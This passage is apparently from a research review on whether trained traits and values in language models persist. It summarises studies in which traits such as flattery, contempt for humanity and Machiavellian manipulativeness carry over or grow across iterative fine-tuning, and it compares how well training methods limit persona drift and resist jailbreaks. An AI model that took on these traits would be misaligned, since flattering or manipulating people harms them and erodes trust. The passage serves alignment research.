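A trait can also persist by passing from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck. They had it answer ordinary questions, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the cycle. "Idempotent" in the title means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.

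With supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly stayed at the same strength or faded. A mystical, gushing manner survived for at least 20 cycles when each cycle included enough examples. Traits rarely became stronger, and small changes could prevent it. A belief in luck grew in a run that began with 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth cycle in a run that began with 26. When the researchers trained on documents instead of conversations, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

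Repeated preference training was the exception. The researchers used DPO to make the newest model's answers more likely and the original model's less likely, and they kept training the same model from one cycle to the next. Traits then often kept growing, sometimes to an extreme. Traits mostly did not keep growing when each cycle restarted from the original model.

The difference makes sense given what each method rewards. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its predecessor's answers, so a model that learns them perfectly has the trait at the same strength as its predecessor. DPO rewards a difference between two sets of answers, and a model can always make that difference larger.

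Roe and colleagues studied copying, not survival through unrelated training. Their results suggest that examples needn't be striking to preserve a trait, because a few hundred ordinary answers per cycle were enough. They also show that the training method can strengthen a trait over time, even if nobody adds a more striking example of it.

### Training methods that limit drift

The method used for later training can also protect what a model has already learned. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six training methods to fine-tune models on harmless tasks such as maths problems. They measured persona drift with questions about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate people).

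The model drifted little at first. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of maths, ordinary supervised fine-tuning increased its agreement with these traits more than any other method. DPO and inoculation prompting also increased it. Two methods caused almost no measurable drift.

One of these was KL-regularized fine-tuning, which penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers:

loss = task loss + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model)

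The KL divergence is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A new model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.04, while one that gives them 0.5 each has a divergence of 0.51. The penalty is therefore much larger for large changes than for small ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues set λ to only 0.001, so the penalty's clear effect is surprising.

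The other was odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines supervised fine-tuning with a term that favours preferred answers over rejected ones. The researchers used safe and unsafe answers as the pairs, which gave ORPO safety information that ordinary fine-tuning lacked. The pairs can't fully explain the result, because DPO had such pairs too and the persona still drifted. ORPO's supervised term may have helped keep the persona from drifting.

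A model that learns less of a new task may also drift less. After 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model got 60% of the maths problems right, against 73.5% for the model trained with inoculation prompts. Comparing the methods at the same level of maths ability would show how much of ORPO's advantage remains.

A stable persona also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. Averaged over all amounts of maths training, jailbreaks succeeded against the KL-regularized model 11.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% after ORPO. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found a similar split between values and jailbreak resistance, so researchers who claim that a model's alignment survived later training should specify which of the two they tested.

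### Adding surprise to these experiments

The persona experiment would be a good starting point for testing the hypothesis directly. The researchers could measure how surprising each comment is to the baseline model, then divide the comments into an expected set and a surprising set, matched for the values they express and the kinds of documents they discuss. A third set could contain the surprising comments with their words shuffled. The researchers would train one model on each set until all three handled the dilemmas equally well, although the shuffled comments may not be able to teach this at all. They would then repeat the experiment, giving each model the same amount of training.

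Researchers would then train each model on chemistry, with and without replay, and test it at several points during training. They could also train the models on data that rewards breaking the constitution, because unrelated data and opposing data seem to have different effects. If surprise makes values more durable, the model trained on surprising comments should lose less of its trained-in values than the others in both kinds of training.

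Reinforcement learning would be the most important addition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* notes that companies already use about as much computing power for it as for pretraining, and that no one knows whether the paper's persona would survive it.
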